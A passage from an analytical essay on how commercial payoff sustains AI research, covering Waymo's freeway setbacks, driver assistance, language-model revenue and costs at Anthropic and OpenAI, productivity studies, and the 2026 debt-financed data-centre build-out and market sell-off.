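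Freeways are part of the difficulty. When Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo paused the rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 5 three of its cars drove into a closed construction area near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every other market but continued its service on city streets.

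Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Being safer than people on average was therefore not enough for the regulator, which wanted proof that the cars could reliably deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be present in thousands. The regulator restricted them all at once, whereas a human driver who makes such a mistake loses at most their own licence.

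### Driver assistance

Ford and GM moved their effort to driver assistance, which steers and brakes but leaves a person in charge. Carmakers can sell a system like this long before it is good enough to drive alone. GM's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, was available on more than 20 models in 2024 and covered over 10 million miles a month. Tesla had about 1.1 million customers for the system it markets as Full Self-Driving, according to DSHR's Blog.

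These sales could have sped up full autonomy, because they bring in revenue and the cars record how people handle unusual situations. GM described its change of plan as a path to fully autonomous personal vehicles. But if this had been the faster route, one might expect the companies that took it to be ahead by now. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times still described Tesla as playing catch-up with Waymo, which had given up on driver assistance 13 years earlier.

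Driver-assistance systems and robotaxis also have different requirements. An assistance system has to be cheap enough for a family car and work on almost any road, but its maker can rely on the driver to take over when it fails. A robotaxi can carry expensive sensors and stay within a mapped area, but it needs a safe response to every failure. Tesla sold its system with few sensors and without the detailed maps that Waymo uses to find a place to stop. A company can therefore keep improving its assistance system and selling more of it without getting much closer to a driverless car.

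Driver assistance also competed with full autonomy for money and people. Courthouse News reports that Ford justified spending more on driver assistance by citing its customers' enthusiasm. Business Insider's *Waymo CEO John Krafcik explains why systems like Tesla's Autopilot could be a 'big problem'* says that several executives left Google's car project in 2016 for companies that planned to sell semi-autonomous cars sooner. Having an alternative that already sold must have made it easier for Ford and GM to give up on robotaxis, though their losses might well have led them to do so anyway. Driver assistance probably slowed work on full autonomy at these two companies, and there is little evidence that it sped up that work elsewhere.

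### The winter that critics expected

In 2018 several critics thought that the failure of driverless cars might hurt the rest of AI. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, warned that the whole field could sharply lose popularity and funding if the cars proved unsafe or never achieved full autonomy. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, thought that the damage to deep learning's reputation was already most visible in autonomous driving. In March of that year, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Tesla had promised full autonomy by 2018, GM by 2019 and Ford by 2021, and Popular Science judged that these dates looked increasingly misguided.

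In 2019, Marcus described a second way an AI winter could start. DeepMind's losses had been roughly doubling each year, and he wrote that if that continued, even Alphabet might eventually pull out and other investors might lose confidence. *AI Winter Sets In*, published the same year, replied that AI now earned significant revenue and depended less than ever on government money. Venture capital funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than in 2017.

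The critics were right about the cars. All three companies missed their dates, and by October 2022 Oreskovic had described the industry's troubles in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*. Shares in Aurora, another developer, fell by about 80% that year. But the downturn did not spread to AI as a whole. DeepMind's loss barely grew in 2019, and Alphabet responded by paying it far more. Speech recognition, translation and advertising continued to improve, and Ford's losses on driverless taxis gave other companies no reason to stop using deep learning to rank advertisements.

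We would expect this if payoff from partial success protects research, but it is not a clean test. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Ford closed Argo, so investors who were tired of driverless cars soon had another kind of AI to invest in. Without ChatGPT, the fall in technology shares in 2022 might have done more damage to AI start-ups and research budgets. Marcus had also foreseen the main reason a collapse was unlikely. He wrote in the same 2019 article that companies might become less enthusiastic about AI, but that its benefits in limited form were too large for them to pull out altogether.

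### Depending on one parent

Waymo got through the same winter with very little revenue because Alphabet kept funding it. A project with the 90% yearly renewal rate from the earlier invented example would have only a 17% chance of lasting from 2009 to 2026, compared with 71% at a 98% rate. Alphabet had unusually good reasons to be patient. Its advertising business made far more money than it could use, and for most of this period its two founders controlled a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not force them to stop funding Waymo.

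A parent company willing to wait can therefore substitute for early commercial payoff, but the project then depends on that company's circumstances and leaders. Argo lost both of its large sponsors within days, because Volkswagen withdrew soon after Ford. By then, both chief executives who had agreed to share Argo in 2020 had left their jobs. DeepMind reported a profit for 2024, but its accounts for that year still rely on a written promise from Google to support it for at least another twelve months.

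Waymo has begun to attract investors other than Alphabet, but Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) cites an earlier report that Alphabet would supply $13 billion of the latest round. Waymo would need about 46 years of sales to match that amount at the revenue Sacra estimates for the end of 2025.

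## Selling language models that still make mistakes, 2020 to 2026

Companies began paying for language models while the models still made elementary mistakes, whereas a driverless taxi earns nothing until it is nearly faultless. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To predict well, it has to learn a lot about grammar, facts and computer code. The same model can therefore translate a letter, draft an advertisement or write a short program without separate training for each.

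### From GPT-3 to coding agents

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and started charging for it a few months later. It said commercial products were one way to fund its long-term goals. The largest version cost $60 per million tokens. Early customers used it for jobs such as drafting marketing copy, where a writer could throw away nine bad slogans and keep one. Sales were small at first. Sacra estimates OpenAI's annualised revenue at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022.

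Programming was a better market. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, built OpenAI's Codex into Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. From June 2022 it cost individuals $10 a month. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) found that users accepted only about 30% of its suggestions. Ignoring a bad one took a second or two, so the good ones didn't have to save much time to be worth the price.

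OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which let anyone use a model by typing to it, and added a $20 monthly subscription in February 2023. The company's annualised revenue rose tenfold in 2023, to $2 billion. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of the people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has also started showing advertisements.

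Anthropic relied more on selling to other companies. In mid-2025 Amodei said most of its revenue came from businesses that built Claude into their own products, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Two coding tools, Cursor and Copilot, accounted for about $1.2 billion of its $5 billion revenue run rate that year, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026).

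By then Anthropic was also selling its own coding agent, Claude Code. An agent is a model that can use tools and work through many steps without waiting for instructions. A coding agent reads a project's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that Anthropic billed 80% of its revenue by use in the first half of 2026. In late 2025 Anthropic projected revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*, and it passed that figure by the end of June.

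### When an unreliable answer is worth buying

Suppose a correct result is worth *V* to the buyer and the model produces one with frequency *p*. Each attempt costs a price *c* and a checking cost *k*. A share *s* of all attempts contains an error that the check misses, and each such error costs *L*. Using the model pays if

*pV* > *c* + *k* + *sL*

In two invented examples, a programmer who costs $100 an hour would need an hour to fix a bug, and a lawyer who costs $300 an hour would need three hours to research a memo. If the model fails, the programmer or lawyer has to do the work anyway, so the attempt saves nothing.

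| | Bug fix | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a correct result | $100 | $900 |
| Frequency of correct results | 70% | 90% |
| Average value per attempt | $70 | $810 |
| Price of the model | $2 | $5 |
| Cost of checking | $20 | $750 |
| Cost of missed errors | $10 (2% × $500) | $200 (1% × $20,000) |
| Net gain or loss | +$38 | −$145 |

The model is right more often on the legal memo than on the programming task, but using it for the memo loses money because the work takes too long to check. The programmer can run the tests and read the changes in 12 minutes, whereas the lawyer has to repeat most of the research to be sure that nothing important is missing. Even if the model were free, using it would still lose $140 per memo. Skipping the check would lose more, because 10% of memos would then contain a $20,000 mistake.

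The memo becomes profitable if the model is reliable enough to use without checking. An unchecked memo loses an average of $150 at 95% accuracy, but gains $59 at 96% and $686 at 99%. The memo therefore has a threshold payoff, while the bug fix is profitable at any accuracy above 32%, if the other costs stay the same.

A general-purpose model can be sold for both kinds of task, and for thousands of others with thresholds in between. Each improvement makes some new tasks worth paying for, so total revenue can grow fairly smoothly even if every task has a sharp threshold. Driverless cars, which have one main job, lack this advantage, and expert systems lacked it too.

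### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024. These figures and the 2025 figures below are from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The company published its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. The quarterly figures are from the amended filing, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

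OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so its figures come from press reports. The 2025 figures are from RTTNews, those for the first quarter of 2026 are from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, and second-quarter revenue is from Sacra. The remaining figures are from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, which Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

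| $ billion | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating result | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 13 | −20.92 |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | 5.7 | −9.3 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | 6.7 | −10.1 (adjusted) |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 10 | −10.9 (adjusted) |

OpenAI's adjusted results leave out some costs, apparently mainly share-based pay. Its adjusted loss in the first quarter was about $7 billion, so its losses grew more in the second quarter than the table suggests. The fairest comparison for the third quarter uses adjusted figures for both companies: Anthropic had a profit of 15% of revenue (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), while OpenAI had a loss of 109%.

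The revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to these models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the costs and capabilities of AI, explains in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that Anthropic counts all the revenue from such sales as its own, while OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026. Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through these partners, so the 2025 figures understate how far ahead OpenAI was.

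Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power that it rented at short notice and high prices, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss doesn't mean that its customers had become unprofitable to serve.

News reports often quote run-rate revenue, which can be much higher than the revenue a company has earned. According to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription income. If those sales were $4 billion and monthly subscription income were $1 billion, the run rate would be $64 billion.

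A fast-growing company's latest month is its best so far, so a run rate based on that month is higher than one based on the previous quarter. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the run rate at the end of July, when four times the previous quarter's revenue would have been only $46 billion. Run rate is still useful for spotting a change in growth early. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. Growth was therefore about 9% over August and September, then 14% in October.

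Anthropic's net loss is a worse guide to its business, because about $94.3 billion of the $104 billion loss in the first nine months of 2026 came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose a lender pays $1 billion for a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion, and the company has to record an $8 billion loss although it has paid nobody. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company after the swap. But the revaluation loss takes no money away from research, and it is large because investors think Anthropic is worth more.

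### How much goes to research

Inference was a minor part of Anthropic's computing bill in 2026, according to an estimate based on the company's IPO filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Anthropic's computing costs ($ billion) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
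| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left after paying to serve its customers, more than twice what it spent on computing for research. It still had about $10.8 billion after partners' fees and marketing. In 2024, by contrast, it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar of revenue, so investors paid for all of its research and part of its customers' usage.

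OpenAI was closer to that position in 2025. It spent $7.5 billion on providing its services, mostly on inference, and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. Together these slightly exceeded its revenue, so investors were still paying for the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development.

Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the models companies release, took a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies at the frontier have many plausible ideas and use most of their research computing to find out which ones work. Revenue therefore pays for many failed experiments, which an investor might have found hard to justify one at a time.

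Customers and researchers do compete for chips in the short run. Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool, doesn't disclose how it divides that pool, and has consistently had more demand than it could serve. OpenAI also had to divide its chips between customers and research in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that training a model with a hundred times the compute of GPT-4 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that this "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needed those chips to answer users and run experiments.

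Over a year or more, however, revenue from customers pays for more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing for research rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving paying customers only a little more than doubled. Cloud partners may control some of the computing behind their sales, so it may not have been available for research anyway. Anthropic's research might have grown even faster with fewer customers to serve, but it is hard to see who would have paid for it.

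The balance between revenue and computing costs can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's computing costs that quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole first half.

### Whether buyers get their money's worth

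High sales show that buyers expect to benefit, but they could be wrong. Controlled studies compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't, and the results vary a great deal by task.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled workers gained much more, and the most experienced gained little. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues) combined experiments with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers with a coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise.

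In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. When using AI, they spent much of their time waiting for the model and checking or repairing its code. Most surveys of AI's benefits rely on users' impressions, which can be wrong even about whether a tool helps.

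METR's result is also out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both margins of error included zero. Many programmers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Models have improved a lot since then, and by late 2026 coding agents could often complete tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day.

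Workers can get faster without their company making more money, for example if they spend the time saved on work that nobody needs. The best-known evidence for disappointing company results is the claim in *The GenAI Divide* (2025) that 95% of corporate AI pilots had produced no measurable return. For the report, Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at MIT, reviewed over 300 publicly reported AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences.

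That evidence is too weak for such a precise number. The sample was small and not random, and the study judged success largely by whether the people interviewed reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The denominator is also unclear. For AI tools built for specific tasks, 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. About 40% of organisations had successfully introduced general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended systems of that kind, so its authors had some interest in finding that existing tools failed.

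The study does support the weaker conclusion that many companies in early 2025 had bought or built AI tools that didn't fit their work. It also found that employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of the companies had bought subscriptions. A pilot's results would be very unlikely to include savings from those personal accounts.

Payment records depend less on memory. By September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company, were paying for AI, only 0.6 percentage points more than a month earlier. Just 1% of companies accounted for 80% of payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. The median start-up with venture capital spent $76 per employee a month, compared with $7 at companies owned by private equity funds. Start-ups can use investors' money to buy tools that don't yet earn back their cost, so their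 spending is weaker evidence of a return.

Existing customers have also greatly increased their spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that for every $100 a group of Anthropic customers spent a year earlier, the group was spending about $900 by September, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. Companies are less likely to multiply their use of a useless tool ninefold than to pay for it for a few months out of fear of falling behind. The figure depends heavily on the largest buyers, since the top 1% of customers supplied 46% of Anthropic's revenue in August.

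The heaviest-spending 1% of companies on Ramp then started to cut back, paying 3.1% less per employee in September than in July. Spending on tokens across Ramp's customers hardly grew for two months, although the number of tokens kept rising. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed this mainly to falling prices.

### Falling prices and short leads

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, Epoch tracked the cost of answering a multiple-choice question from a difficult science test with a model that scored at least 81.25%. The data begin in 2023, and prices for other kinds of work may have fallen at a different rate.

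Cheaper models make more tasks worth automating, mainly those where price was the obstacle. If sorting a customer's email is worth one cent and costs five, no company will pay for it. A year later it costs about 0.4 cents, and a company may want to sort millions of emails. The same price cut would save less than $2 on the bug fix in the earlier example, and the legal memo would still lose money.

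If prices fall 13-fold, usage has to grow 13-fold to keep sellers' revenue level, unless customers move to newer and more expensive models, as many do. Models less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The company estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, but revenue still grew by $5.4 billion because customers used the models so much more.

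Open-weight models shorten how long developers can charge a high price for a new model, because many companies can run open-weight models and compete on price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $250 million a month after inference costs. It recovers its development cost in eight months. If an open-weight competitor arrives after four months and halves its monthly earnings, recovering that cost takes twelve months, and by then many customers will have moved to a newer model.

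Customers don't switch as soon as a competitor's model takes the lead on a benchmark. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer because large customers have built Claude into their systems. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* expects the leading companies to remain profitable, partly because usage helps them improve their products. But it acknowledges that switching is almost effortless for customers who buy several companies' models through one platform.

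Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand was nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. The jump in October, soon after Anthropic released better and cheaper models, fits his explanation better, although that is only one month of data. If he is right, customers respond within a few months to changes in the relative quality of models.

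Anthropic may have helped its competitors catch up. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September came from customers who were breaking its rules. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these probably included other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic cut those customers off in August.

Short leads give language-model companies a stronger incentive to keep doing research. In the earlier invented example, rising upkeep costs gave the owners of a profitable system a reason to stop improving it halfway. A language-model company that stopped would save billions of dollars at first, but its best model would face open-weight competition within about four months. The company uses its revenue to develop the next model, which it needs to keep most of that revenue.

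## Investment ahead of revenue and the risk of a bust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's revenue now covers most of its running costs, but the company buys much of its computing power 12 to 18 months before using it, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic and the companies that build the data centres therefore have to guess future demand. Suppose a cloud company expects AI sales to grow tenfold in three years and builds enough capacity for that. Fivefold growth would normally count as a great success, but here it would leave half of the capacity idle. The company would still owe interest to its lenders, and investors would have little reason to pay for more capacity.

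Funding for AI could fall sharply even while AI systems keep improving and selling. Suppliers of expert systems had a similar problem in the 1980s, when investors funded them in expectation of a market about ten times larger than the one that developed.

### Spending by the hyperscalers

At the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of $720–740 billion for 2026, up from about $640 billion in January, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Some of this money has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total includes spending outside its cloud business.

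The table combines Fitzgerald's yearly figures with quarterly figures from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after running costs and capital expenditure.

| $ billion | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
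| Amazon | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |

A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow in the same quarter. All three are now spending more than they bring in and borrowing to help cover the difference. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) reports that hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. The Week's *The AI bubble* gives $83 billion for the big four in 2025 and $214 billion so far in 2026. The figures presumably differ because The Week counts fewer companies or different kinds of debt.

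Even $214 billion is less than a third of what the four companies plan to spend this year, so their existing businesses still pay for most of it. Specialist cloud companies that rent out data centres for AI, such as CoreWeave, have much less to fall back on. The Week puts their combined borrowing at $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip makers now invest in the companies that use their chips, lend to them and guarantee their debts. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion example. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic can't pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference.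 For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes in place of cash for some lease payments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest compounds, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash as it falls due. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If revenue fell short, Anthropic would need outside funding more, and these terms would make it more expensive or harder to get.

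Nvidia has similar ties to OpenAI. According to The Business Times, it has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on one campus, and OpenAI will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which buys its chips, and has agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. The Week cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements that more than half of the money invested in AI companies between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI companies.

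Critics call this circular financing. Suppliers of expensive equipment have often lent to their customers, and Broadcom probably understands the demand for its chips better than a bank does. But a sale the seller helped finance is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary sale. Such financing also concentrates losses. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and its investment, and would have to honour its guarantees.

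Anthropic relies on Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft for almost half of its revenue. The Week also presents this as part of the circle, but that is mostly a misunderstanding, because much of the revenue comes from outside customers who buy Claude through those companies' cloud services. It is more worrying that "a significant portion" of Anthropic's customers, by its own disclosure, are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. A slump that made investors unwilling to fund Anthropic could therefore also reduce its revenue.

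### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to Observer, with payments running to 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments because those agreements set no fixed amount. However, AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that allow termination or depend on conditions.

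Much of the rest is due whether or not anyone uses Claude. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Anthropic's customers have made few such promises. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* notes that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has started offering them discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, but in June it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

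Anthropic has plenty of money for now. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before its share offering and still had $131 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. The share offering and a private sale of shares to business partners then raised $107.3 billion, bringing the total to roughly $250 billion after fees.

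A rough calculation shows how long that could last. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the commitments falls before the end of 2030. If revenue stays at the third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, and Anthropic raises no more money and cancels nothing, it would collect about $290 billion by the end of 2030. Together with the $250 billion, that makes $540 billion. After its commitments, it would have almost $90 billion left, or about $21 billion a year, for salaries, partners' fees and everything else. That is slightly less than its third-quarter spending on these, which ran at about $23 billion a year, not counting the donation charges.

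Anthropic could therefore just about survive four years without growth, but if its revenue halved, it would be nearly $60 billion short before paying salaries.

### How much revenue the spending needs

The economist Jared Bernstein and his co-author report in the newsletter econjared that several independent estimates of the revenue needed to justify this spending are surprisingly close. By these estimates, companies would need an additional $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they make now. They stress that such estimates are speculative because they depend on judgments about how fast equipment loses value, what return investors need and when the revenue arrives.

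A simplified version shows how much these judgments matter. Start with $730 billion of spending, the middle of the range for 2026. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. Assume that all four companies divide their money this way and that the data centres last 20 years. If investors want a yearly return *r* on equipment that costs *C* and lasts *n* years, it has to bring in

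*C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

every year after running costs. At a 10% return, that is about $23 a year for every $100 of servers and $12 for every $100 of data centres, or $139 billion a year in total. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the companies need twice as much, about $280 billion a year, from one year's spending.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed each year ($ billion) |
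|---|---|
| None | 280 |
| Servers last 3 years instead of 6 | 440 |
| Investors need 15% instead of 10% | 330 |
| Running costs take 70% of revenue instead of 50% | 460 |
| All three | 830 |

Spending in later years raises the revenue the companies need. If the four companies spend $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and each year's equipment starts earning immediately, they need about $1.8 trillion of revenue in 2030 on the original assumptions. If running costs take 70% of revenue, they need $3.0 trillion, the top of the range that Bernstein reports. Changing only the assumption about running costs can therefore change the required revenue by more than $1 trillion.

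How long servers last mostly affects when companies need the revenue. If servers last only three years, the revenue needed in 2028 is about $1.7 trillion instead of $1.0 trillion. The revenue needed in 2030 is $2.0 trillion instead of $1.8 trillion, a smaller increase because by then the companies have retired the servers they bought in 2026 and 2027. Short-lived servers are therefore especially risky if customers take a few years longer than expected to adopt AI.

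### Growth and unmet demand

Adding five or six times the present revenue by 2030 would take growth of roughly 60% a year. Optimists can point out that the largest cloud businesses are already growing almost that fast. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% from a year earlier and Microsoft Azure's grew 48%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39%. Their combined cloud revenue grew about 55%, and Amazon expects its cloud business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

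Cloud revenue includes what OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing, and some of that money came from investors, which makes AI's commercial success look greater than it is. But cloud revenue also includes ordinary storage and web hosting, which presumably grow more slowly than AI, so these figures may understate AI's growth.

Anthropic's quarterly sales growth slowed to just under 50% in the third quarter. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) notes that growth of 50% a quarter would still multiply sales about fivefold in a year, though each quarter would have to add billions more in new revenue than the last. Since Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, new data centres should fill quickly.

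A shortage at today's prices might not persist at the prices needed to pay for the data centres, however. Bloomberg Opinion cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens they used, up from 23% a year earlier. The shift to open-weight models is a bigger problem for Anthropic and OpenAI than for the hyperscalers, which can charge customers for running any model.

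Even Bernstein's co-author, who thinks AI is in a financial bubble, expects companies to make the technology profitable eventually. He doubts only that they can do so fast enough to justify the investment. The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about timing, and a delay of three or four years would matter much more to a heavily indebted cloud company than to Alphabet.

### The markets in autumn 2026

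In October, investors became more worried about timing. The main index of American chip shares fell by 14% in the month to October 23, and CoreWeave lost more than 38%. After the hyperscalers reported their third-quarter results, their combined value fell by almost $900 billion. The Week reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost another $1.3 trillion in November.

Doubts about AI spending were only part of the cause of November's fall. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes it to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections. By December 1, Nvidia's shares were about 34% below their October record. Shares in general traded at 17 times expected earnings, the lowest multiple since 2023.

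Anthropic nevertheless completed the largest share offering in history on November 19. It priced the shares at $83, above its expected range of $70–78, and raised $81.3 billion. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' unexercised options and similar rights. They briefly fell below $83 the following week, but finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reports a record high on December 3.

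The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.4%. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Shares in Oracle, which has a contract worth around $300 billion to supply computing power to OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

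So far, the value of AI companies has fallen sharply, but AI research has not lost funding. A company that can raise over $100 billion during a sell-off has no immediate shortage of investors. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it loses more money and has postponed its own listing until 2027. If investors reject that offering, it will be better evidence of a funding problem than another weekly fall in Nvidia's share price.

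### Railways and optical fibre

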